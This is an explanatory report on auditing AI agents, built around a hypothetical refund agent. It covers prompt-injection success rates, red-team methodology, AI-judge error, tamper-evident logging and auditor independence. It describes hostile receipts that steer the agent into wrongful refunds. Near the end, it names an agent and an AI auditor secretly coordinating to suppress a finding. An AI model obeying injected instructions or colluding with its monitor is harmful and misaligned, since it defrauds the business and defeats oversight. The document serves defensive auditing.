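| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 22 models | 27.1% for indirect attacks | Near 100% within 10 for most models, using selected attacks |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% | Not measured in the same way |
| Gray Swan's set, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
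| Gray Swan's set, Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Gray Swan's set, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated in the text of the card | 8.5% within 15 |

The results for Fable 5.1 and Astra are not directly comparable because the models were tested in different configurations. OpenAI's model ran with its safeguards enabled. Anthropic's ran without its safeguards against prompt injection, but with general filters that sent 23% of runs to an older model. The two sets of attacks also differed slightly in size, at 1,804 and 1,810.

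Averages over scenarios hide large differences. Fable 5.1's 1.0% combines 4.1% for agents that operate a screen, 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that call tools. The refund agent calls tools, so the result is encouraging for a retailer that uses the model, although it is a result for the model and not for the retailer's agent.

Single-try success rates are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. VentureBeat describes a February 2026 test by Anthropic of an agent that operates a screen. Without safeguards, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time (57.1% with safeguards). If every try had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than the average. An auditor should therefore report both the share of attempts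 that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In the *How Vulnerable* competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% per attempt, yet at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The retailer can use the attack success rate and its other controls to estimate how much it could lose. If customers send 10,000 hostile receipts in a year and 0.1% of them work, the agent requests 10 wrongful refunds. The $200 limit keeps the total loss to at most $2,000 unless employees approve larger refunds. Without a working limit, the loss could be far higher at the same success rate.

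### When the judge makes mistakes

The auditor can determine the outcome of many attempts directly from records. For example, a payment record shows whether the agent requested a refund. Other failures are harder to recognise, such as when the agent reveals part of another customer's address in an otherwise ordinary message. Thousands of conversations are too many to read closely, so testers often use an automated judge, usually another AI model, to decide which attempts succeeded.

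A judge's detection rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to report both rates or neither, because a judge that flags every run has a perfect detection rate.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low failure rate. Imagine 1,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. A judge with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about nine of the successes and about 20 harmless runs. The raw result would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct it:

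true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1%.

Missed failures matter more when the result is clean. If a judge catches only 60% of successful attacks and never raises a false alarm, 300 independent attempts without a flag put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1.7%, rather than the 1% a perfect judge would give. A judge with a known 2% false-alarm rate should flag about six of 300 harmless runs, so if it flags none, the auditor should check that it was running.

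*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) shows one way to reduce these errors. The study tested whether automated attacks could make three Anthropic models give harmful help. A panel of five judge models re-examined every apparent success and accepted it only if at least four agreed. This removes many false alarms, but it cannot recover successes that the original judge missed, because the panel did not review them. Agreement among the judges is also weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

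An auditor can measure the judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs, including runs that the judge passed. Since real failures may be too rare to appear in that sample, the auditor can add some known ones. The auditor can check the test as a whole in the same way. If the auditor puts the unrepaired payment tool back into a staging copy and the planned tests do not find the two $150 refunds, the tests need more work.

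Controls can also raise false alarms. A filter that rejected every receipt would stop every hostile one but leave the retailer without a working refund service. The auditor should include genuine receipts in the test and report how many the agent wrongly refuses.

### Fixed suites and adaptive attackers

A fixed test suite is a set of attacks that the tester prepares in advance and runs unchanged. In adaptive testing, the attacker studies the agent's responses and changes the next attack accordingly.

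Fixed suites allow comparison. The auditor can run the same 900 receipts before and after the retailer edits its prompt, and another auditor can repeat the test. OpenAI reruns attacks that worked in earlier rounds to check that a new model resists them, and runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

A test suite can become too easy. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. A developer may also train its model on attacks much like those in the suite. OpenAI addresses this in its fixed jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an automated attacker that it did not use to generate training data.

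Which model the attacks were developed against matters as much as how old they are. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reran selected successful attacks against other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who had only those attacks would have found none that worked on Opus 4.5, even though people had already attacked it successfully in 13 scenarios. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

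Updating a suite fixes some of these problems but makes results harder to compare. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's set. In its September card, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then the company had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and had started to include answers from fallback models. A reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

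Adaptive testing comes closer to what a determined attacker would do. According to *How Vulnerable*, the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* easily got past defences that had reported success rates of 0%. But the result then depends heavily on the attacker's ability. Anthropic describes tests with two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the results without the safeguards against prompt injection:

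| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Even with the extra safeguards on, Fable 5.1's rate rose from 2.05% to 12.80%. An auditor who reports an adaptive test without describing the attacker leaves out much of what determined the result.

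Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantages unrealistic. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it later attacked, whereas a real attacker does not know the target system and risks detection with each further attempt. The risk of detection is only partly reassuring for the retailer. Two hundred hostile receipts on one order would stand out only if someone were watching for them, and the attacker could spread them over many accounts. The auditor can test whether the retailer notices such attempts.

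Adaptive testing deserves more weight than a fixed suite in a conclusion about the security of one agent. If the tester finds a way to obtain a wrongful refund, the test has demonstrated a weakness in the retailer's agent, however unusual the attacker. If the tester finds nothing, the zero-failure formula fits poorly because the tester kept changing the attacks instead of sampling them from a fixed pool. The record should then describe the tester's skills, tools and hours as well as the number of attempts. A fixed suite is better for showing whether a change made the agent more or less secure.

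The two methods work well together if every successful attack is added to the fixed suite. After a repair, the auditor should run each attack several times. *How Vulnerable* found that successful attacks did not always work again on the same model, with repeat rates of 50% or more for the more robust models. If an attack works half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing an unrepaired flaw, but five runs have only about a 3% chance.

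### How long a result lasts

The September figures describe Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the release of Fable 5.1. The new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers that section.

A retailer that switches models cannot assume the newer one is at least as secure. In Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 2.64% against the newer and more capable Fable 5.1. The auditor can rerun the fixed suite of attacks on the new version within hours, and a clear rise in failures would justify delaying the switch. A clean result would be weaker evidence because the auditor developed those attacks against the old model, so the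 new one still needs some new adaptive testing.

The model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. For example, if a supplier adjusts the filter that sends some requests to an older model, a different mix of models will answer the retailer's customers. The auditor should find out whether the supplier identifies the model behind each response and gives notice of changes to its filters. Without that information, neither the retailer nor the auditor can tell when the test result stopped applying.

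## Whether the records can be trusted

An auditor cannot watch every refund as it happens, so most of what they learn about the agent's everyday work comes from records, such as the agent's own summaries, the payment tool's log and the supplier's list of which model answered each request. The retailer or one of its suppliers controls each of these records and could change it.

Suppose that on 9 April a fault lets the payment tool pay a $340 refund that no employee approved. Three days later an engineer finds the fault and hides it by adding an approval to the log in a colleague's name. In May the auditor selects this refund because it exceeded the $200 limit, and finds the approval. The payment processor's statement confirms the amount but doesn't show whether anyone approved it. Although the auditor has picked the right record for testing the limit, the false approval will lead them to the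 wrong conclusion.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each record by who could have altered it without anyone noticing. Two other scales in their paper grade the auditor, one by who controls it and the other by what technology it shares with the agent.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, and anyone who controls it or its records |
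| 1 | An ordinary log that the agent cannot edit | The retailer's staff, the hosting company, or whoever runs the logging system |
| 2 | Signed records in a log with an outside witness | Whoever runs the software that creates the records, but only before the witness is involved |
| 3 | Signed and witnessed records from software running in attested hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

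Each grade includes the protections of the grades below it. An audit's evidence grade is the lowest grade among the records that the auditor's conclusion requires. If the retailer produces grade 3 records of every order lookup but keeps approvals in an ordinary log, a conclusion about approvals still rests on grade 1 evidence.

A record can have a high grade without being tested evidence. A grade 3 record of a $40 refund is very hard to forge, but a $40 refund does not test the $200 limit.

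### One refund, from tool call to audit

To reach grade 2, the retailer needs the payment tool to sign its records. When the agent requests the $340 refund, the tool records the order number, amount, time and any approval, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record has not changed since it was signed. If the engineer adds an approval on 12 April, the signature no longer matches the record. But an engineer with access to the private key can sign the altered record again.

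The retailer can prevent this by committing to the record early. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the record produces a completely different string. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one. For four records with the hashes h₁ to h₄, the software hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

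Here H is the hash function. The root depends on every record in the tree, so nobody can alter a record without changing the root. Each evening the retailer sends the latest root to an outside witness, such as a public registry or the auditor, which stores it with the date. The witness receives only the root, which is 32 bytes long with a common hash function, and never sees the refunds.

In May the auditor makes three checks:

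1. **Signature.** The auditor uses the public key to confirm that the record matches its signature.
2. **Inclusion.** If the $340 refund is the third record, the retailer supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor computes h₃ from the record, combines it with these two hashes and compares the result with the root that the witness holds. For a tree of 6,000 refunds, the retailer would have to supply at most 13 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below.
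3. **Consistency.** The log keeps growing, so the witness holds a series of roots. Another short list of hashes shows that each later tree contains all the earlier records, unchanged and in the same order. Without this check, the retailer could build a new tree on 12 April with a cleaned-up version of 9 April, send its root to the witness as usual and pass the inclusion check against that root.

The engineer's altered record now fails verification, even with a fresh signature, because it no longer leads to the root from the evening of 9 April. If the retailer had sent roots only once a week, the engineer might have changed the record before the witness received anything. Signing and witnessing protect a record only once it is committed, so the auditor should find out how much time passes between writing a record and committing it.

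Hardware attestation deals with this gap. Some processors can run software in protected memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) explains that AMD's version encrypts this memory so that a cloud company's administrators cannot access the data. The processor also hashes the software it has loaded and signs the resulting value, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. That key is part of the root of trust, the component that everything else relies on.

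The auditor compares the measurement with the published value for the reviewed version of the payment tool, then confirms that the attestation covers the key that signs the refund records. If the key exists only inside the protected memory, the engineer cannot use it to sign an invented record, even seconds after the refund.

| What someone does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Adds an approval without having the signing key | Signature check |
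| Alters a committed record and signs it again | Inclusion check |
| Rebuilds the log and sends the witness a new root | Consistency check |
| Signs an invented record before commitment | Attestation, if the key never leaves the protected memory |
| Breaks the hardware's protection | None of these checks |
| Approves the refund from a colleague's account | None of these checks |
| Runs a payment tool with a faulty limit | None of these checks |

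Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust or the witness, and they acknowledge that attacks on protected memory have succeeded before. They also point out that attestation proves which code and configuration ran, not that they behaved correctly. Before its repair, the retailer's payment tool would have produced flawless grade 3 records of two $150 refunds on one order. Those records would help the auditor by preserving both refunds accurately, but someone would still have to add them up to find the overpayment.

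Attestation can also miss settings that the software loads after the processor measures it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of guardrails that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, a fault that attesting the package would not have caught. If the payment tool reads its $200 limit from a database each morning, someone could change the limit to $20,000 without changing the measurement. The auditor needs a signed record of the limit in force at the time of each refund.

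### Authentic but incomplete records

A record can pass all these checks and still cover less than the auditor thinks. Suppose the payment tool made 6,000 refunds in April, but the retailer's export tool stops after 5,000 rows. The retailer signs the exported file and commits its hash to a witnessed log. Nobody has tampered with anything, but the last 1,000 refunds are missing. If the 60 refunds that took an order past $200 were spread evenly over the month, about 10 of them are missing too.

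Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements of this problem from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Certisyn keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses, with 4,734 observations, and stores a hash of what each address returned. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the software received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its read limit. The other eight sent compressed data that the software cut off at the same limit and that then expanded beyond it. The hash of a truncated page is correct for the part that arrived, so Certisyn could have signed, witnessed and attested it.

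Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations. Of these, 294 had the same number of bytes as before, so a check that compared only length would have missed nearly 99% of the changes. Similarly, if the retailer compared only the number of refunds in its log with the number on the processor's statement, the counts could match even if one refund had gone to the wrong card.

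These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in verification, and they describe web pages rather than agent logs, so they do not measure how often an agent's log is incomplete. They do show that the problem occurs in a real system built to produce trustworthy records, and that a higher evidence grade would not have solved it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require a declared scope for every load-bearing record, an idea they credit to Certisyn's report. It has three fields, which the retailer might fill in as follows for its April log:

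- **Completion:** the export ran to the end.
- **Population:** all refunds that the payment tool processed from 1 to 30 April.
- **Exclusions:** 14 refunds that engineers made as tests, and all refunds from the old bulk-refund function, which has its own log.

If a record has no declared scope, the auditor may use it only for conclusions about what it captured, whatever the record's grade. Among the records that its conclusions depend on, the audit report also gives the share with a declared scope.

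Complete coverage is assessed separately, rather than as a fifth grade above attestation, because it does not fit the order of the grades. Each grade exposes every alteration that the grade below it exposes, and more. The retailer could have a complete log that anyone can edit, or an attested log that stops at row 5,000. If a single grade covered both faults, a reader would not know which one a low grade referred to.

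An auditor can test the scope that the retailer declares. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that a third party re-derive the exclusions from the stated population. The auditor could also pick refunds from the payment processor's statement and ask the retailer for each one's record and inclusion proof. A refund without a record would show that the log is incomplete. Picking refunds from the log could not reveal this, because every refund in the log has a record.

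### TRACE, a proposed standard

Most agents do not produce grade 3 records today, and auditors would have trouble comparing such records if every company used its own format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to create a common format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (the protected execution described above), introduced it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would provide neutral governance.

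The format combines existing internet standards for attestation, software identity and public logs. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's software package, includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record identifies the agent, the model and its version, the type of processor and the measurement of the software. It also contains a hash of the policy, a note that the software enforced it, and the sensitivity of the data. For tool calls, it gives their number (three in the sample) and a hash of the list. Other fields describe how developers built the software, give an outside verifier's verdict on the attestation and link to an entry in a public Merkle registry. A reader can check the record without contacting whoever issued it.

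In Infosecurity Magazine's report, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that widespread use of TRACE would let companies limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". The sample record supports a narrower claim, because it contains only a hash of the tool calls. The auditor must still get the list of calls from the retailer and compare it with the hash. If a call were missing from that list, the call count would reveal it, but calls that bypass the recording software are not counted. A bulk-refund function outside that software could pay out thousands of dollars without affecting the record, and the sample has no field for declaring the functions it leaves out.

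The model field in the sample names Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and includes a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produced. A retailer that rents a model over the internet has no copy of the weights to hash. Its own hardware can attest to the software that calls the model, but not to what runs on the supplier's computers. Unless the supplier also attests to its own systems, the hash is only the supplier's claim inside a signed record. TRACE can provide stronger evidence when a company runs an open-weight model on its own attested hardware.

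A signature does not make a record accurate, as the sample's dates show. Its time of issue, stored as the number of seconds since 1970, is 23 June 2025, but the date in its registry link is 23 June 2026. The mismatch hardly matters in an illustration, but in a real record the signature would still verify, and the auditor would have to notice the discrepancy.

The Linux Foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as the developers of TRACE. TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. These are serious backers, but AMD and Intel make processors that TRACE relies on, and OPAQUE sells software for them. It is less clear who will run the technical work. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), like the first announcements, named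 the Coalition for Secure AI as its host. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

The June package was a "developer preview", with a warning that later versions might break compatibility. It supports Intel and AMD processors with protected memory and Nvidia's H100 chip, and includes a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. TII plans to try the standard in its own systems. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in the first 10 weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure is a poor measure of how many companies produce TRACE records.

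One alternative to TRACE is *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft specification from February that uses two of the same internet standards to make records of an agent's conversations auditable. An auditor in late 2026 should be ready to check signatures and attestations in several formats.

### Cost, privacy and dependence on hardware

The calculations take little computing power. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the work of verification grows in proportion to the number of load-bearing records. An ordinary laptop could check all 6,000 of April's refunds in seconds. For grade 2, the retailer mainly has to protect a signing key and send one short root to a witness each day. It also has to start early, because if it signs its March log in May, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since May.

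Grade 3 takes more work. The retailer has to move the payment tool to a supported processor and publish a new measurement whenever the code changes. Someone also has to review each version, because a measurement of unreviewed code proves very little. A retailer that updates its software every week would have to repeat the measurement and review every week.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a record of a refund may contain a customer's name, address and complaint. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher grades mean keeping more records for longer. They recommend making only the records an audit depends on tamper-evident, rather than records of everything the agent does. The retailer cannot know in April which refunds an auditor will ask about in May, so it should choose records by type, such as every payment, approval and change to the limit. If staff chose case by case, they could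 leave out embarrassing records.

The retailer can also keep customers' details out of the shared log, since the witness needs only hashes. Someone who knows the order number could still work out the refund amount from a plain hash by trying every likely amount until the hash matched. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it. If the retailer later deletes the record and its random value at the customer's request, the remaining hash reveals nothing useful about the customer. The auditor can still verify the rest of the tree but can no longer check that refund, so the retailer should agree on retention periods with the auditor beforehand.

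The objection to hardware attestation is that it replaces trust in the retailer with trust in a chip manufacturer. This is often worthwhile, since a manufacturer has little reason to help one retailer hide a $340 refund. It is less worthwhile if many companies depend on the same chip and someone finds a flaw in it, because all their records then lose grade 3 protection at once. Verifiable inference, which proves mathematically that a particular model produced an output, could reduce dependence on chip manufacturers, but Ghanem and Al-Bander consider it not yet ready for production use with the largest models.

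Signatures can also become less secure over time. The key in the TRACE sample is of a type that a large quantum computer could break, which would let someone forge signatures on old records. TII is contributing quantum-resistant methods so that records stay trustworthy for as long as companies must keep them. In the meantime, a root that a witness already holds offers some protection, because a forger would also need a record that leads to the same root. Known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken such signatures.

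### Where ordinary logs are enough

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors treat the reliability of evidence as a matter of degree, and an ordinary log can be reliable enough if they have another way to check it. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, takes a stricter view, arguing that "evidence that cannot be independently verified is not evidence".

Refund amounts are a good example because the payment processor keeps its own record of every payment, which the retailer cannot edit. If the auditor gets the statement directly from the processor and it matches the log, attesting the amounts would add little. Similarly, an auditor who requests a $201 refund as a test and watches the card for a payment does not need the retailer's log to learn whether the money arrived.

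Low stakes also justify ordinary logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest grade 1 as the minimum for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 for safety-critical ones, but they describe these thresholds as placeholders. In their theoretical model, grade 3 evidence made no difference until they added a fifth fault, in which the provider invents records before committing them. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, which defines levels for software that governs agents, likewise lists hardware-attested proof only at its highest level, for regulated industries. Legal requirements may be weaker. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but not to make them tamper-evident.

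However, Grade 1 includes both a file that any engineer can edit and a log in storage that only a separate security team can reach. The security team's log is better evidence, and the auditor can test the restriction by asking an engineer to try to change an entry. For a small retailer, limiting access this way may be a more sensible first step than attested hardware.

Ordinary logs are weakest where the retailer has the only record and the people who can edit it have something to hide. This is true of approvals and of the history of the $200 limit. No outside company recorded that an engineer switched off the limit's check for nine days in March. For these two kinds of record, the retailer should aim for grade 2, which would have exposed the approval that the engineer added on 12 April. Grade 3 becomes worthwhile if the auditor has reason to fear that staff would falsify records as they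 create them.

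## Who gathers the evidence, and what they share with the agent

Signed and witnessed records can prove that a tester sent the refund agent 900 hostile receipts and that the agent refused them all, but not that the receipts were a serious test. A tester who hopes the retailer will hire them again may pick easy ones. An honest tester can also make mistakes, for example by checking the agent's decisions with an AI model that misses the same forgeries as the agent.

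Ghanem and Al-Bander grade these two problems separately. The principal grade depends on who controls the auditor, and the substrate grade depends on how much technology the auditor shares with the agent. Both run from 0 to 3, like the evidence grades for records.

### Control and payment

| Principal grade | Who controls the auditor | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent, or the people who operate it | The support team reviews its own agent |
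| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | The retailer's internal auditors |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A security firm under contract to the retailer |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | An insurer sends its own testers |

The auditor assigns the grade by mapping who deploys, hosts, pays and can instruct each party. Anyone can check the map against contracts and payment records. Most third-party audits of algorithms are grade 2 today, and almost no auditors would qualify for grade 3. Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own, even if it has some distance from the product teams.

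Some of the best evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there hired private firms to audit their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when true emissions were typically higher. After the researchers changed how the audit market worked, auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the standard. The plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed the market as a whole, the results don't show how much of the distortion came from payment alone.

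A business partner who reads an audit of the refund agent usually has nothing to compare it with. This makes a flattering audit harder to detect than a flattering pollution reading, which can be compared with a second reading of the same chimney.

A contract can promise the auditor the same fee whatever the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. Testers of the most capable AI models also need the developer's permission to test the next model, so they may soften their conclusions to keep their access, even if a charity pays them.

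The principal grade does not measure how well an auditor resists such pressure. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denied this, saying that its materials were standard templates and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. Whatever the truth about Delve, a firm that rubber-stamps reports and a firm that works carefully would both get grade 2 if their clients hired and paid them.

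### The profession's reply

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, wants stricter professional standards for assessors. Schellman earns money from client-paid audits, so Desai has an interest in those standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord that the White House reached with large AI companies in September. The accord calls for independent assessments of the companies' safeguards without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, apply defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that a firm is competent and impartial, would add another check.

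Brundage and colleagues propose more specific safeguards. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, audit firms should keep consulting separate from assurance, and people who move between the two sides should wait before working on an audit. No single client should provide a large share of a firm's income. Other professions often cap this share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues note that those limits may be hard to meet because there are few leading AI developers.

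Another proposal is an oversight body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do this for financial auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI equivalent could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare the results.

Legal liability gives auditors another reason to be careful, since a negligent report could cost them money. But audit firms usually have far less capital than AI developers, so they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of enormous claims. Brundage and colleagues therefore support limited legal protection for auditors who follow established practice, as long as at least one of the developer and the auditor remains liable.

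These safeguards are strongest where someone can repeat the work. A second firm could rerun the retailer's $201 test in minutes, so a lie about the result would be easy to catch. Scope is harder to check, because a client-paid auditor could report every result honestly and still agree to leave the old bulk-refund function out of the audit. A reader of a grade 2 audit should therefore find out who set the scope and whether the auditor was free to widen it.

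Changing who pays would address the conflict more directly. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, large business customers and industry levies as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer whose policy covers only wrongful refunds has little reason to pay for tests of whether the agent leaks customers' addresses.

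### Technology that auditor and agent share

Most rules on independence deal only with people and money. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, ISO 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared technology. A UK government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they should be. An outside firm could satisfy both and still check the refund agent using the same model the agent runs on.

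Ghanem and Al-Bander use "substrate" for the technical components that an AI system depends on and whose failures it inherits. These include the model, the data that shaped its behaviour, its tools, its guardrails and the computers it runs on.

| Substrate grade | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | The same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A different model version, but the same tools, guardrails or hosting |
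| 2 | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a cloud provider in common |
| 3 | No learned component, and a separate route to the data |

An auditor can reach grade 3 by combining models from several vendors with fixed checks that anyone can reproduce. If either side withholds information about its technology, the grade cannot exceed 1.

A person who repeats a check counts as grade 3 for that check. So does a short program that adds up the refunds on each order, provided it gets the data independently of the agent. If it reads an export that stops after 5,000 rows, it will miss any later rows, just as the agent's reports would. The programmer may also share a misunderstanding with whoever configured the payment tool. If both think the $200 limit applies to each payment rather than each order, the program will accept two $150 refunds on one order.

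Shared blind spots existed long before AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. An AI auditor and an agent that use the same model are in a worse position because they share components from the outset.

### How much a second opinion adds

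The chance that an agent and its auditor both miss a fault has two parts. The first is the chance that two unrelated misses coincide, and the second is an extra amount that grows with the correlation between their misses. If each misses the same share of faults, p, and ρ is the correlation, the formula is:

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the AI auditor each miss 10% of forged receipts. If their errors are uncorrelated, 1% of the forgeries get past both, so the auditor catches 90% of those the agent missed. If their errors are perfectly correlated, they miss the same forgeries and the auditor catches none of them. At a correlation of 0.44, about 5% get past both, so the auditor catches about half of those the agent missed.

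Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the value of 0.44 from a study of AI judges, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 across all pairs of models. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones under the design-effect formula, which also reduced the 900 similar receipts to 58. Ghanem and Al-Bander round 2.18 to two, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

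All nine judge models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and giving more weight to the accurate ones barely helped.

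Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed on. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the main set of items also carried only as much information as about six independent ones.

Changing vendors did little to solve the problem. The average correlation was 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the models came from different companies. Attacks also carried over between vendors in the public competition on hidden instructions.

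Kohli's judges classified short texts and did no auditing, and their developers have since released newer models. An auditor can directly measure how often a particular agent and an AI auditor make the same mistakes. For example, the auditor could plant 200 forged receipts and have both the refund agent and the AI auditor examine them. If the agent misses 20 and the AI auditor misses 18 of those 20, the AI auditor adds very little, whichever company made its model.

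Hiring more AI auditors of the same kind does not necessarily help. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some faults are missed by every reviewer that uses the agent's technology, so the proportion of faults missed by the whole panel stops falling after three or four reviewers. For a same-family panel it levels off at 9.0%, when each reviewer alone misses 10%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that these levels are upper limits on the proportion missed. At the error correlation for reviewers from different vendors, nine reviewers might miss anything from 0.94% to 4.64% of faults, depending on whether some faults are impossible for all of them to find or merely hard. Kohli's 51 shared errors suggest that some problems do cause every model on a panel to fail, but they don't show how common such problems are in audits.

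### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags mismatches. They consider four kinds of fault:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a mismatch.
- A supplier's invoice appears twice, with different payment details.
- An employee edits the agent's log afterwards.
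- The agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

To calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports each fault the agent missed, they multiply the chance that an AI auditor catches the fault by the chance that the audit team reports it. The result is zero if the available records could not reveal the fault.

| Audit | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret coordination |
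|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, ordinary logs | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, attested records | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, ordinary logs | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

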